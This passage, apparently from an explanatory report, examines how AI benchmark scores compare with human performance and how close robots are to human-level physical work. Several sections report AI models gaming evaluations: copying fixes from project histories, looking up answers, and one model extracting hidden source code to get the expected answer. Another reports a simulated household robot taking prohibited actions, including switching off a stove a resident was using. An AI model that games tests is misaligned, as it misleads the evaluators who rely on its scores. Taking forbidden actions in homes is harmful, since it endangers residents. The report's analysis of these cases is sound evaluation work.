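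These figures are less rigorous than they look. GPT-5 scores zero for memory, so its geometric mean should be exactly 0, but Fourati reports 16% because he replaces every zero with one millionth. The result depends heavily on that number, which is arbitrary because nobody can measure memory finely enough to justify one tiny value over another. For the current profile, replacing zeros with one thousandth gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 31%, one millionth gives 15%, and one billionth gives 8%.

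The geometric mean also exaggerates small improvements in the lowest scores. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 30 out of 100 and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54%. Fourati, who ran a similar simulation, sees this as a sign of how much a bottleneck matters. It could equally be a reason not to trust a single overall score, since a slightly better memory wouldn't take a system from no general intelligence to halfway to it.

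Fourati also notes that GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2 are closer to its 24% than to 58%. But the ARC-AGI-2 scores and the 24% measure different things, and they could be close by coincidence. Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 because a harness stored its reasoning, so an ARC score can rise without the model itself gaining any long-term memory.

For most practical purposes, which ability a model lacks matters more than how that gap affects its average score. A model with no sense of rhythm can still draft contracts, but one that forgets the client overnight needs a new briefing every morning.

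## What can a comparison between AI and human benchmark scores establish?

A benchmark comparison can establish that one AI system, run in a certain way, did as well as certain people on certain tasks. Any broader conclusion needs evidence that the tasks represent the wider ability, that the scoring is right, and that the people and the system worked under comparable conditions. Several widely used benchmarks have failed to meet at least one of these requirements. Such faults can make AI look better or worse than it is.

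### Who the humans are and what they may do

Researchers call the human result that they set beside an AI score a human baseline. Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark and the people who took it averaged 75%. Whether the model "beats humans" depends on several details:

- Which people took the test. GPT-4's rank on the bar exam fell from about the 90th percentile to slightly below the median when the comparison changed from February candidates to first-timers who passed.
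- How many there were. If only ten people took the test and their scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, their average is uncertain by about 11 points either way. The model's five-point lead could easily be chance.
- How hard they tried. The experienced attorneys who failed Foster's simulated bar exam had nothing to gain from passing.
- What time and tools each side had. The law professors who lost to Gemini spent about three minutes on each answer and did no research.
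- How many attempts the model had. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If something then picks out the successful attempt, the model will outscore a person who solves the problem half the time but gets only one try.
- How much computing the model used. GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort.

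Developers often leave such details out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology. Under it, developers should state how many people took part, how they were recruited, the testing conditions, and how the human test differed from the AI test. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences.

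### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Most benchmarks for language models have no human baseline. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and found that 32.4% included a comparison with people. The rest can't support a claim of human-level performance until people are tested on them. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers of most of the papers couldn't tell whether a lead was due to chance.

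It was often unclear what the benchmarks measured. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions concerned ideas researchers disagree about, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% took at least some questions from human exams or other existing sources.

Questions written for people can be subtly misleading as tests of AI. The AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

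The review covers nothing after 2024, and newer benchmarks may be better. Its percentages are approximate, because reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Comparing benchmarks can help show what they measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two conditions from psychology. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The second condition matters a lot for language models because larger training runs tend to raise all their scores together.

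Human judges need as much scrutiny as human test takers. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) used 20 criteria for reproducible work to examine how language research papers report human evaluations of AI writing, and found clear gaps. Researchers increasingly use such evaluations to decide whether an AI judge is reliable, so a careless human evaluation can undermine later studies that have no human judges.

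### Unfair tasks and remembered answers

Even a careful human baseline is of little use if the tasks are faulty. The best-documented example is SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. A model receives a description of a real software bug and the code from before the repair, then writes its own repair. Hidden tests, mostly taken from the original programmers' work, check the result. OpenAI suspected that some of the tasks were unfair, so in 2024 it had engineers screen 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

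Many of those 500 were faulty too. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was that the tests required details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one.

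The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, no AI or human programmer could honestly score above 83.6%. The top score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. That rise may have been slow because few fair tasks were left to solve, not because AI progress in programming was stalling.

Models could still pass some of the unfair tasks by reproducing answers from their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't specify, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information about it from the software's release notes. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.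 SWE-bench Verified scores were therefore too low for models that worked out a repair themselves and too high for models that had been trained on one.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The top score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Human-supervised AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

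A model can score 80.3% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because a broken task doesn't always make the model fail. Some faults help it. The engineers thought the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was weak tests, which can pass an incomplete repair.

Some models also found the answers during the test. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the software projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools and AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it passed. When Cursor sealed the records and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

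Looking up answers inflated Opus 4.8's score by much less than the 63% suggests. The tasks where it copied a repair account for about 55 of its 87 points, but it lost only 14 points when it could no longer look anything up. It could apparently have produced about three-quarters of the copied repairs itself. Cursor sells a competing model, so its figures need independent confirmation.

### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong answers

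Benchmark makers often look for questions that current models get wrong. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI did so for Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of expert-written questions in subjects from mathematics to classics. This stops a test from being too easy, but it also raises the share of questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong and the question stays in the test.

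Suppose, for example, that experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and that models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. If the benchmark's makers keep only the questions that models seem to get wrong, they keep 190 good questions and about 50 bad ones, which raises the share of bad questions from 5% to about 21%. This selection effect helps explain why OpenAI found so many faults in SWE-bench Verified, since OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 had trouble with.

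Humanity's Last Exam also has no obvious human baseline. No individual knows enough mathematics, biology and ancient languages to do well on all of it, so a "human expert" score has to combine many specialists, each answering questions in their own field. A model could outscore every specialist on the whole exam and still score below the combined team.

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a revised version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42% of them. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest set, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrections may explain some of the rise but can't plausibly explain most of it.

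### When scores reach the top

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. Suppose one model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 99% chance. On a 100-question test, their scores will differ by two questions on average, about as much as chance alone would typically produce. Yet the first model makes three times as many mistakes, which a company using it thousands of times a day would notice.

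A saturated benchmark has no harder questions left, but the ability it samples may extend much further. FrontierMath's problems have definite answers that a program can check. A perfect score would show that a model can solve very hard problems of that kind, but not that it can decide which problems are worth solving, as mathematicians also have to do.

Saturation can also hide how good a model is. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how difficult a task Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, measuring difficulty by the time a person would need. Astra did so well that the paper could only place the answer between 8 minutes and an hour.

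### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR introduced this way of measuring AI in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), to express what models can do in terms that people understand. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group estimates it:

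1. METR collects self-contained tasks with clear goals, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it lacks reliable timings, it relies mostly on experts' estimates.
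3. It runs the model six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
5. It finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It can be written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

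odds of success = (H / t)^k

H is the 50% horizon, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and k controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds of success are 1, which is a 50% chance.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so (289 / 27)^k = 4, which makes k about 0.58. The curve then gives these predictions:

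| Time a skilled person needs | Opus 4.5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Headlines usually give the 50% horizon, but few employers would want an assistant who fails half the time. For work that has to be right, even an 80% success rate may be too low. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

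GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, never on another third, and some of the time on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length.

METR's human standard is lower than "skilled professional" may suggest. Its testers know the field but have never seen the project, so they resemble a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the software would probably finish much faster. If so, a model that can do a task METR counts as eight hours long may be doing work that would take an established employee only a few hours.

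### How precise the horizons are

The estimates are very rough for strong models. For Opus 4.5, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, GPT-5's rose by 55%, and that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The models had not changed, and METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance.

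The comparison is weakest for long tasks. The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. In May 2026, when METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Time horizons also depend on the choice of curve. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost certain to continue the exponential trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes, but longer tasks got steadily harder. Equal distances on METR's chart therefore needn't represent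 equal gains in ability. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

### Small errors over many steps

A simple calculation seems to explain why models find long tasks hard. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, its chance of getting them all right is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

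This assumes that the result of one step has no effect on the chances of success at another. Real steps do depend on each other, partly because a programmer or a model can notice a mistake and go back to fix it. If the model repairs four out of every five errors, its failure rate per step drops from 5% to 1%, and its chance of completing the task rises to about 82%.

Errors also tend to cluster. A model that misunderstands the assignment may get every step wrong. In the extreme case, all the errors fall in the same 5% of projects and the other 95% succeed. But accuracy may also decline as work accumulates and the model loses track of earlier decisions, in which case the 36% estimate would be too high.

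METR's figures for Opus 4.5 don't fit a constant rate of error. If the model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes (289 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). The reported 80% horizon is only 27 minutes, so some fairly short tasks must be hard for Opus 4.5 for reasons other than their length, while it manages some much longer ones. The same seems true of GPT-5, which always solves some tasks and never solves others of similar length.

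### Cheating, and work that is hard to score

METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how it treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
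|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success overstates what the model can do. But counting it as failure, as METR usually does, may understate it, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly.

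METR has since extended its tests. Its November 2026 update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models did less well on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

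The difference may come partly from training. Developers can easily train a model on mathematics and code, because a program can check each answer and reward the correct ones. Rewarding a good choice of research topic is much harder, because its value may take years to become clear. Benchmarks that a program can score therefore tend to test what models have practised most, so they are a doubtful guide to performance on other tasks.

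Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons badly misrepresent AI at work. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, which imply much shorter horizons than METR's chart does. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from the chart predicted. These data are a good reason not to turn a benchmark horizon into a forecast about jobs. METR gives the same warning because its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. But the company data don't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks, and success on a company's internal work may mean something different from success on a benchmark.

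### How a test can underestimate AI

Poor testing can hide ability as well as exaggerate it. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which can be difficult for a model. A model that solves a problem but puts the answer in the wrong place may get no credit. Instructions can also affect scores, as they did for GPT-4 on the multiple-choice bar questions.

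The software around the model can have a similar effect. When METR moved its tests to a new system, it found that GPT-4o and o3 had scored significantly higher on the old one, although the effect on most horizons was small. ARC-AGI-3's two harnesses produced a much larger difference. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes sensible precautions. The researchers fixed faults they found in the testing software during their first large runs, checked that they could reproduce OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4, and documented their hardware in case it affected the scores.

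Success and failure therefore need different checks. If a model succeeds on a fair task without cheating or remembering the answer, it can do that task, at least some of the time. If it fails, the cause might be the model, the instructions, the harness or the answer key. A low score is good evidence of inability only after someone has tried hard to get the model to perform as well as it can.

### A checklist for claims of human-level performance

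- Which tasks did the AI do, and how well do they represent the ability in the claim?
- Which people did the same tasks, how many were there, and did they have a reason to try?
- Is the human figure an average, the best individual's score or the combined score of a team?
- Did both sides have similar time, tools and numbers of attempts, and what did the AI's run cost?
- Could the AI have memorised the answers, looked them up or exploited the scoring?
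- Has anyone independent checked the tasks and the answer key?
- How large is the uncertainty, and are the scores too close to the maximum to compare?
- Does the success rate suit the intended use, or would one failure in five be too many?
- Who ran the test, and do they gain from the result?

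## How close are machines to human-level physical work?

Machines are at or near human level in a few kinds of physical work and far below it in most others. Driverless cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the cities they serve, and some warehouse robots move goods at about human speed, but both work in settings that suit them. Handling varied objects is much harder. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten robot models on 18 real tasks, and the best succeeded in 12.8% of trials. People who controlled the same robots remotely succeeded every time.

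### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox dates from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops robot models, gives the newer example that language models can solve mathematical olympiad problems at a gold-medal level but can't write down the answers with a pencil.

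Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had up to a billion years to refine sight and movement, so people do both well without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. He argued that it feels difficult because people are still bad at it, and that it need not be difficult for a machine.

The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* disputes both the paradox and its usual explanation. Nobody has tested the paradox by taking a fair sample of tasks and rating how hard each one is for people and for machines. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. They have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. The essay also suggests that reasoning may depend on the older skills of perception and movement. The reasoning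 programs that Moravec admired worked only in closed domains with fixed rules, such as stacking blocks.

Computer vision is the best counterexample to Moravec's paradox. It was a standard illustration of the paradox until about 2012, when deep learning made machines much better at recognising objects. This is a good reason not to use the paradox as a forecast. It is more accurate as a description of the present, because machines do much better on written tests than on robot tests, whatever the cause.

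Some narrower explanations for the gap have more evidence behind them, including a shortage of data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had a comparable store of recorded hand movements, and ordinary video doesn't show how hard a hand is gripping. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning* credits tens of thousands of hours of good robot data for the continued strong performance of π0.5, an older model from Physical Intelligence that newer ones often fail to beat. Companies now pay for such data. CCStartup relays a Los Angeles Times report on workers in countries like India who strap cameras to their faces and spend all day folding towels.

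Slow control is another obstacle, at least for general language models. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), three such models had median task times of 3.6 to 10.4 minutes, about 80% of which was spent waiting for the model to respond. A robot controlled this slowly can't react in time when a cup starts to slip. Smaller models built for robots respond much faster, so slow responses don't explain their failures.

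Errors also have worse consequences in physical work. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) observe that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass. Physical mistakes are harder to undo, since a robot can't restore a broken glass or uncook pasta the way a language model can usually rewrite a bad paragraph.

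A lack of funding may also explain part of the gap. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* points out that robotics has had fewer resources than other AI research. The effect of funding is hard to separate from the shortage of data, since a better-funded field could have collected more.

### From camera images to movements

Many current robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. It typically works in a loop:

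1. Software converts small patches of each camera image, the words of the instruction and often the robot's joint positions into lists of numbers.
2. A neural network that has already learned from many images and texts combines them. This earlier training helps it connect the word "mug" with the object on the table.
3. Another part of the network produces a short sequence of movements, such as the joint angles and gripper positions for the next second.
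4. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, takes new pictures and starts again.

The third step is the least like ordinary text generation. Several models, including π0.5, use a method called flow matching. During training, the computer mixes a recorded movement *a* with random noise *n*:

x = (1 − t) × n + t × a

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network takes the mixture x, the images and the instruction as input, and learns to predict a − n, the direction from the noise to the movement. When the robot is working, the network starts from fresh noise and adjusts it in small steps along the predicted direction. If the noise puts a joint at 10 degrees and the correct angle is 40, the difference is 30 degrees, which takes ten steps of 3 degrees. The network does this for all the joints and moments in the sequence at once.

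This method helps because a task often has several good solutions. A robot can reach around the left or the right side of a bottle, but the average of the two paths would knock it over. Different random starts can lead to different complete movements instead of an average of them.

Most of the recorded movements come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The person may move a pair of "leader" arms that the robot copies, while a computer records the images and motions. The model then learns to imitate the motions. Hard tasks can take thousands of demonstrations. Rivière and Denain report that Google DeepMind used 2,000 to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe and 3,000 for a messier version. The robot succeeded 70% of the time on the easy version and 40% on the messier one.

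Broad training before task-specific practice seems to help. In 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the Toyota Research Institute compared a model trained this way with models that had each learned only one task. The broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks.

Simulation lets a robot practise thousands of times without breaking anything. It also makes tests inexpensive and repeatable, but it only approximates friction, contact and camera noise. NVIDIA, which sells simulation software, warns that a model trained and tested in the same simulated environment may have memorised the setup, which is a form of test contamination.

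### Two independent tests on real robots

The real-world part of RoboDojo used three types of two-armed robot, with six tasks each. Every model had ten attempts at each task, 180 in total. Before each attempt, the testers overlaid an image of the intended starting position on the live camera feed and arranged the objects to match. The researchers come from universities, and a non-profit foundation maintains the leaderboard without commercial funding.

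The best model, π0.5, succeeded 23 times. It stacked bowls in six of its ten attempts and stood bottles upright in five, but it never hung the mugs, plugged in the charger or put the cap on a pen. The runner-up succeeded in 7.2% of its attempts and the weakest model in none. With partial credit, π0.5 scored 22.9 out of 100, so it completed part of the task in some of its failed attempts.

In the human baseline, people completed every trial with the same arms and grippers, which shows that the models were limited by their control of the hardware rather than by the hardware itself. The people were expert operators who each had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped collect the training data. A beginner would probably do worse with the remote controls, though most adults could presumably do the tasks easily by hand.

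Chen and colleagues also tested 30 models on 42 simulated tasks. The best model averaged 8.8%, compared with 76% for three expert operators in virtual reality. On tasks designed to test the effect of changes to the scene, the best model's score fell from 22 to 1.6 when the researchers varied the background, lighting and clutter.

These results date from 3 July 2026. The benchmark's own team trained the models for the tasks, and did only one training run per robot in the real-world test, so the models' makers might have got better results. Some leading companies' private systems, including Figure's and Tesla's, weren't in the comparison.

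*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) measured the speed and success of four models controlling a single robot arm. The best model took about seven times as long per item as a person using the same arm. The arm moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another in about 990 runs, including 396 with a person at the controls. During the models' runs, the operator didn't know which model was running, according to *Introducing PhAIL*. Arkhangelskiy works for Positronic Robotics, which ran the test but didn't make any of the models.

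That figure combines slowness with failure, because an item that the robot loses counts as 240 seconds. Suppose a person needs 10 seconds per item, while a model needs 30 seconds but loses one item in five. The model's average is then:

0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 240 = 72 seconds

The model would count as about seven times slower, although its successful moves took only three times as long.

In Positronic's figures for April 2026, reported in *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), robots needed human help about every four minutes on average, or roughly 15 times an hour. A worker who has to step in that often can't supervise many robots. The task was also fairly easy, since the models had trained on all four kinds of object.

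### Unfamiliar homes

A factory can arrange its shelves to suit a robot, but a household robot has to work in homes as they are. Figure, a US maker of humanoid robots, reports that its robot completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes it hadn't seen before. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that Figure ran the test itself but counted any attempt that needed a safety intervention as a failure. The 56% success rate is far above the best RoboDojo score, but the tasks were different and no outsider has repeated Figure's test.

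*HomeLoop* (2026), a study in simulation, shows why testing a household robot in a single home isn't enough. Gemma, an open language model from Google, controlled the robot. Its success rate on the same set of tasks was 60.3% in the main test house and 42.0% across ten other homes. It took prohibited actions in the other homes but never in the main house. In seven of the eight homes where it faced one cooking task, it switched off a stove that a resident was using.

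Some robots on sale still depend on people. 1X sells its NEO robot with remote supervision by staff, who take over chores it can't do alone. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites MIT Technology Review's assessment that NEO still needs a remote operator for most tasks. Only the work that the robot does by itself is evidence about AI.

Videos can hide human help in other ways, and they can also hide how slowly a robot works. In the most advanced furniture-assembly demonstration that Rivière and Denain found, a robot held the planks of an IKEA shelf while a person drove in all the screws. In a cooking demonstration, people peeled and cut the ingredients before a pair of robot arms cooked them. Some bedroom-tidying videos ran at up to ten times normal speed.

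Rivière and Denain assessed what robots could do on 14 tasks without human control. They gave more credit to robots that coped with new places and objects, but few demonstrations tested this.

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
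| Works in the lab | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot use | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Full commercial use | Picking and placing varied goods, navigating underwater |

Many of the success rates the table draws on are companies' own claims. Physical Intelligence, for example, reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robots have folded clothes in a home they hadn't seen before, but jeans took them at least ten times as long as they take a person.

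### Factories and warehouses

Warehouse robots have the best commercial record. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers for customers such as Gap, apparently faster than people do. Amazon's Vulcan picks mixed goods from storage at close to human speed and calls a worker when it can't handle an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time. But both robots have narrow jobs. Vulcan works in an area without people, and an employee has to move Stretch into place before it can start.

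Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. BMW has tried Figure's robot at its South Carolina plant, where the robot moves parts from containers to trolleys. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that a BMW logistics executive said it was still slower than people. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that the Chinese maker UBTech says its Walker S2 achieves 30% to 50% of a human worker's productivity, and that the company aims for 80% by 2027. UBTech has little reason to understate its own product's performance, so the 30% to 50% estimate is fairly believable.

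City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* gives one of the more detailed reports of humanoid robots in a factory. ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, uses about a dozen of them to load parts. The article reports a success rate above 98% and a cycle time of 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 seconds for a skilled worker. In a year, the robots ran for around 1,000 hours and helped to produce over 60,000 parts. If that is their combined running time, they averaged about one part a minute, which is slower than the reported cycle time. At that pace, a 98% success rate would mean about one failed cycle an hour. The article doesn't identify who supplied the figures.

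Reporters have found it hard to check such claims in person. 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how companies declined repeated requests to visit factories with humanoids, usually saying the robots had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment. At a trade fair, the reporter watched a prototype garment robot take ten seconds to put a piece of cloth on a table. The head of the company that makes it put its efficiency at 20% to 30% of a person's.

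Sales of humanoid robots are a poor guide to how much work the robots do. Shipments quadrupled in 2026, but most of the robots are in laboratories and showrooms (Sellers, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, 2026). Even stairs and doors remain a problem. When Quanta Magazine asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics whether his company's robot could handle any staircase or doorway, he said, "Not reliably" (*Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff*, 2026).

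### Driverless cars

Driving is the strongest example of physical performance at or above human level. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, published a study of 56.7 million driverless miles. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities. By September 2025 the company had counted 127 million driverless miles, with 91% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

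Waymo produced these comparisons itself, but US regulators require companies to report crashes, so outsiders can check much of the data. The distance is too short for a firm conclusion about deaths alone. US drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so average drivers would be expected to have only one or two in 127 million. The human standard also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating it doesn't prove that the cars drive better than a careful professional.

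Driving suits a machine in several ways. A car has few controls and mostly has to avoid touching things, whereas a robot hand has to touch them with the right force. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate, and remote staff can advise a car in unclear situations. A car that drives safely across Phoenix can't carry the passenger's suitcase to the door, so its driving record is little evidence of how well machines can do physical work in general.

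### Language and movement on a common scale

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has asked specialists to rate AI on nine abilities, each on a five-level scale where level 5 is roughly full human ability. One of the abilities, manipulation, means handling objects. Another, "robotic intelligence", covers moving from place to place, planning and dealing with people.

| Ability | Current level | Typical task at that level | Typical task at level 5 |
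|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Scoring essays | Describing a video automatically |
| Vision | 3 | Guiding a self-driving car | Understanding any scene in real time |
| Manipulation | 2 | Putting toy blocks in a container | Helping a person get dressed |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivering goods along mapped routes | Assisting a disabled person at home |

The one-level difference between language and manipulation seems small given the robot test results, but the levels aren't equal steps, and nobody has shown that level 3 in language is as far from human ability as level 3 in manipulation. The ratings are also a trial version from the time of GPT-4o. The OECD's experts thought language models struggled with reasoning at the time, and the models' reasoning has improved a great deal since. Robots have improved too, but the RoboDojo results in cluttered scenes fit the OECD's description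 of level 2 quite well, so the gap may have grown.

### What a written exam can predict

A person who passes the bar exam has probably walked into the exam hall, opened a door and picked up a pencil. The exam doesn't test these abilities because nearly every candidate has them or gets help. A language model's pass is no evidence that it has them. A harder exam wouldn't provide that evidence either, because a model can explain how to hold a pencil without being able to hold one.

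GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar video games in fewer moves than most people, but did badly at controlling a simulated kitchen robot. *CAPEX* (2026) gave the model 20 attempts at each of 18 tasks. The model placed a mug under a coffee machine three times, moved an object from the counter to a cabinet twice, and never moved one from a drawer to the counter. With a method that let it learn from experience, it succeeded 6, 12 and 13 times on those tasks, respectively. The first results therefore reflected a lack of relevant practice as well as the model's limits.

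Written ability helps with deciding what to do, which is one part of physical work. A robot that tidies a bedroom has to know that socks go in the laundry basket and books on the shelf. Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help the robots track their progress. An exam result could provide some evidence of how well a robot will plan, but very little evidence of whether it can handle objects without dropping them.

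Having people do the physical work with a language model's advice doesn't fully make up for machines' lack of physical skill either. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. Some could consult language models of the time, while the others had only the internet. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the models may have helped a little. Language models already did very well on written biology tests by then, but their help didn't reliably lead novices to succeed in the laboratory. Newer models might help more, but the trial didn't test them.

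### Why the gap could close quickly

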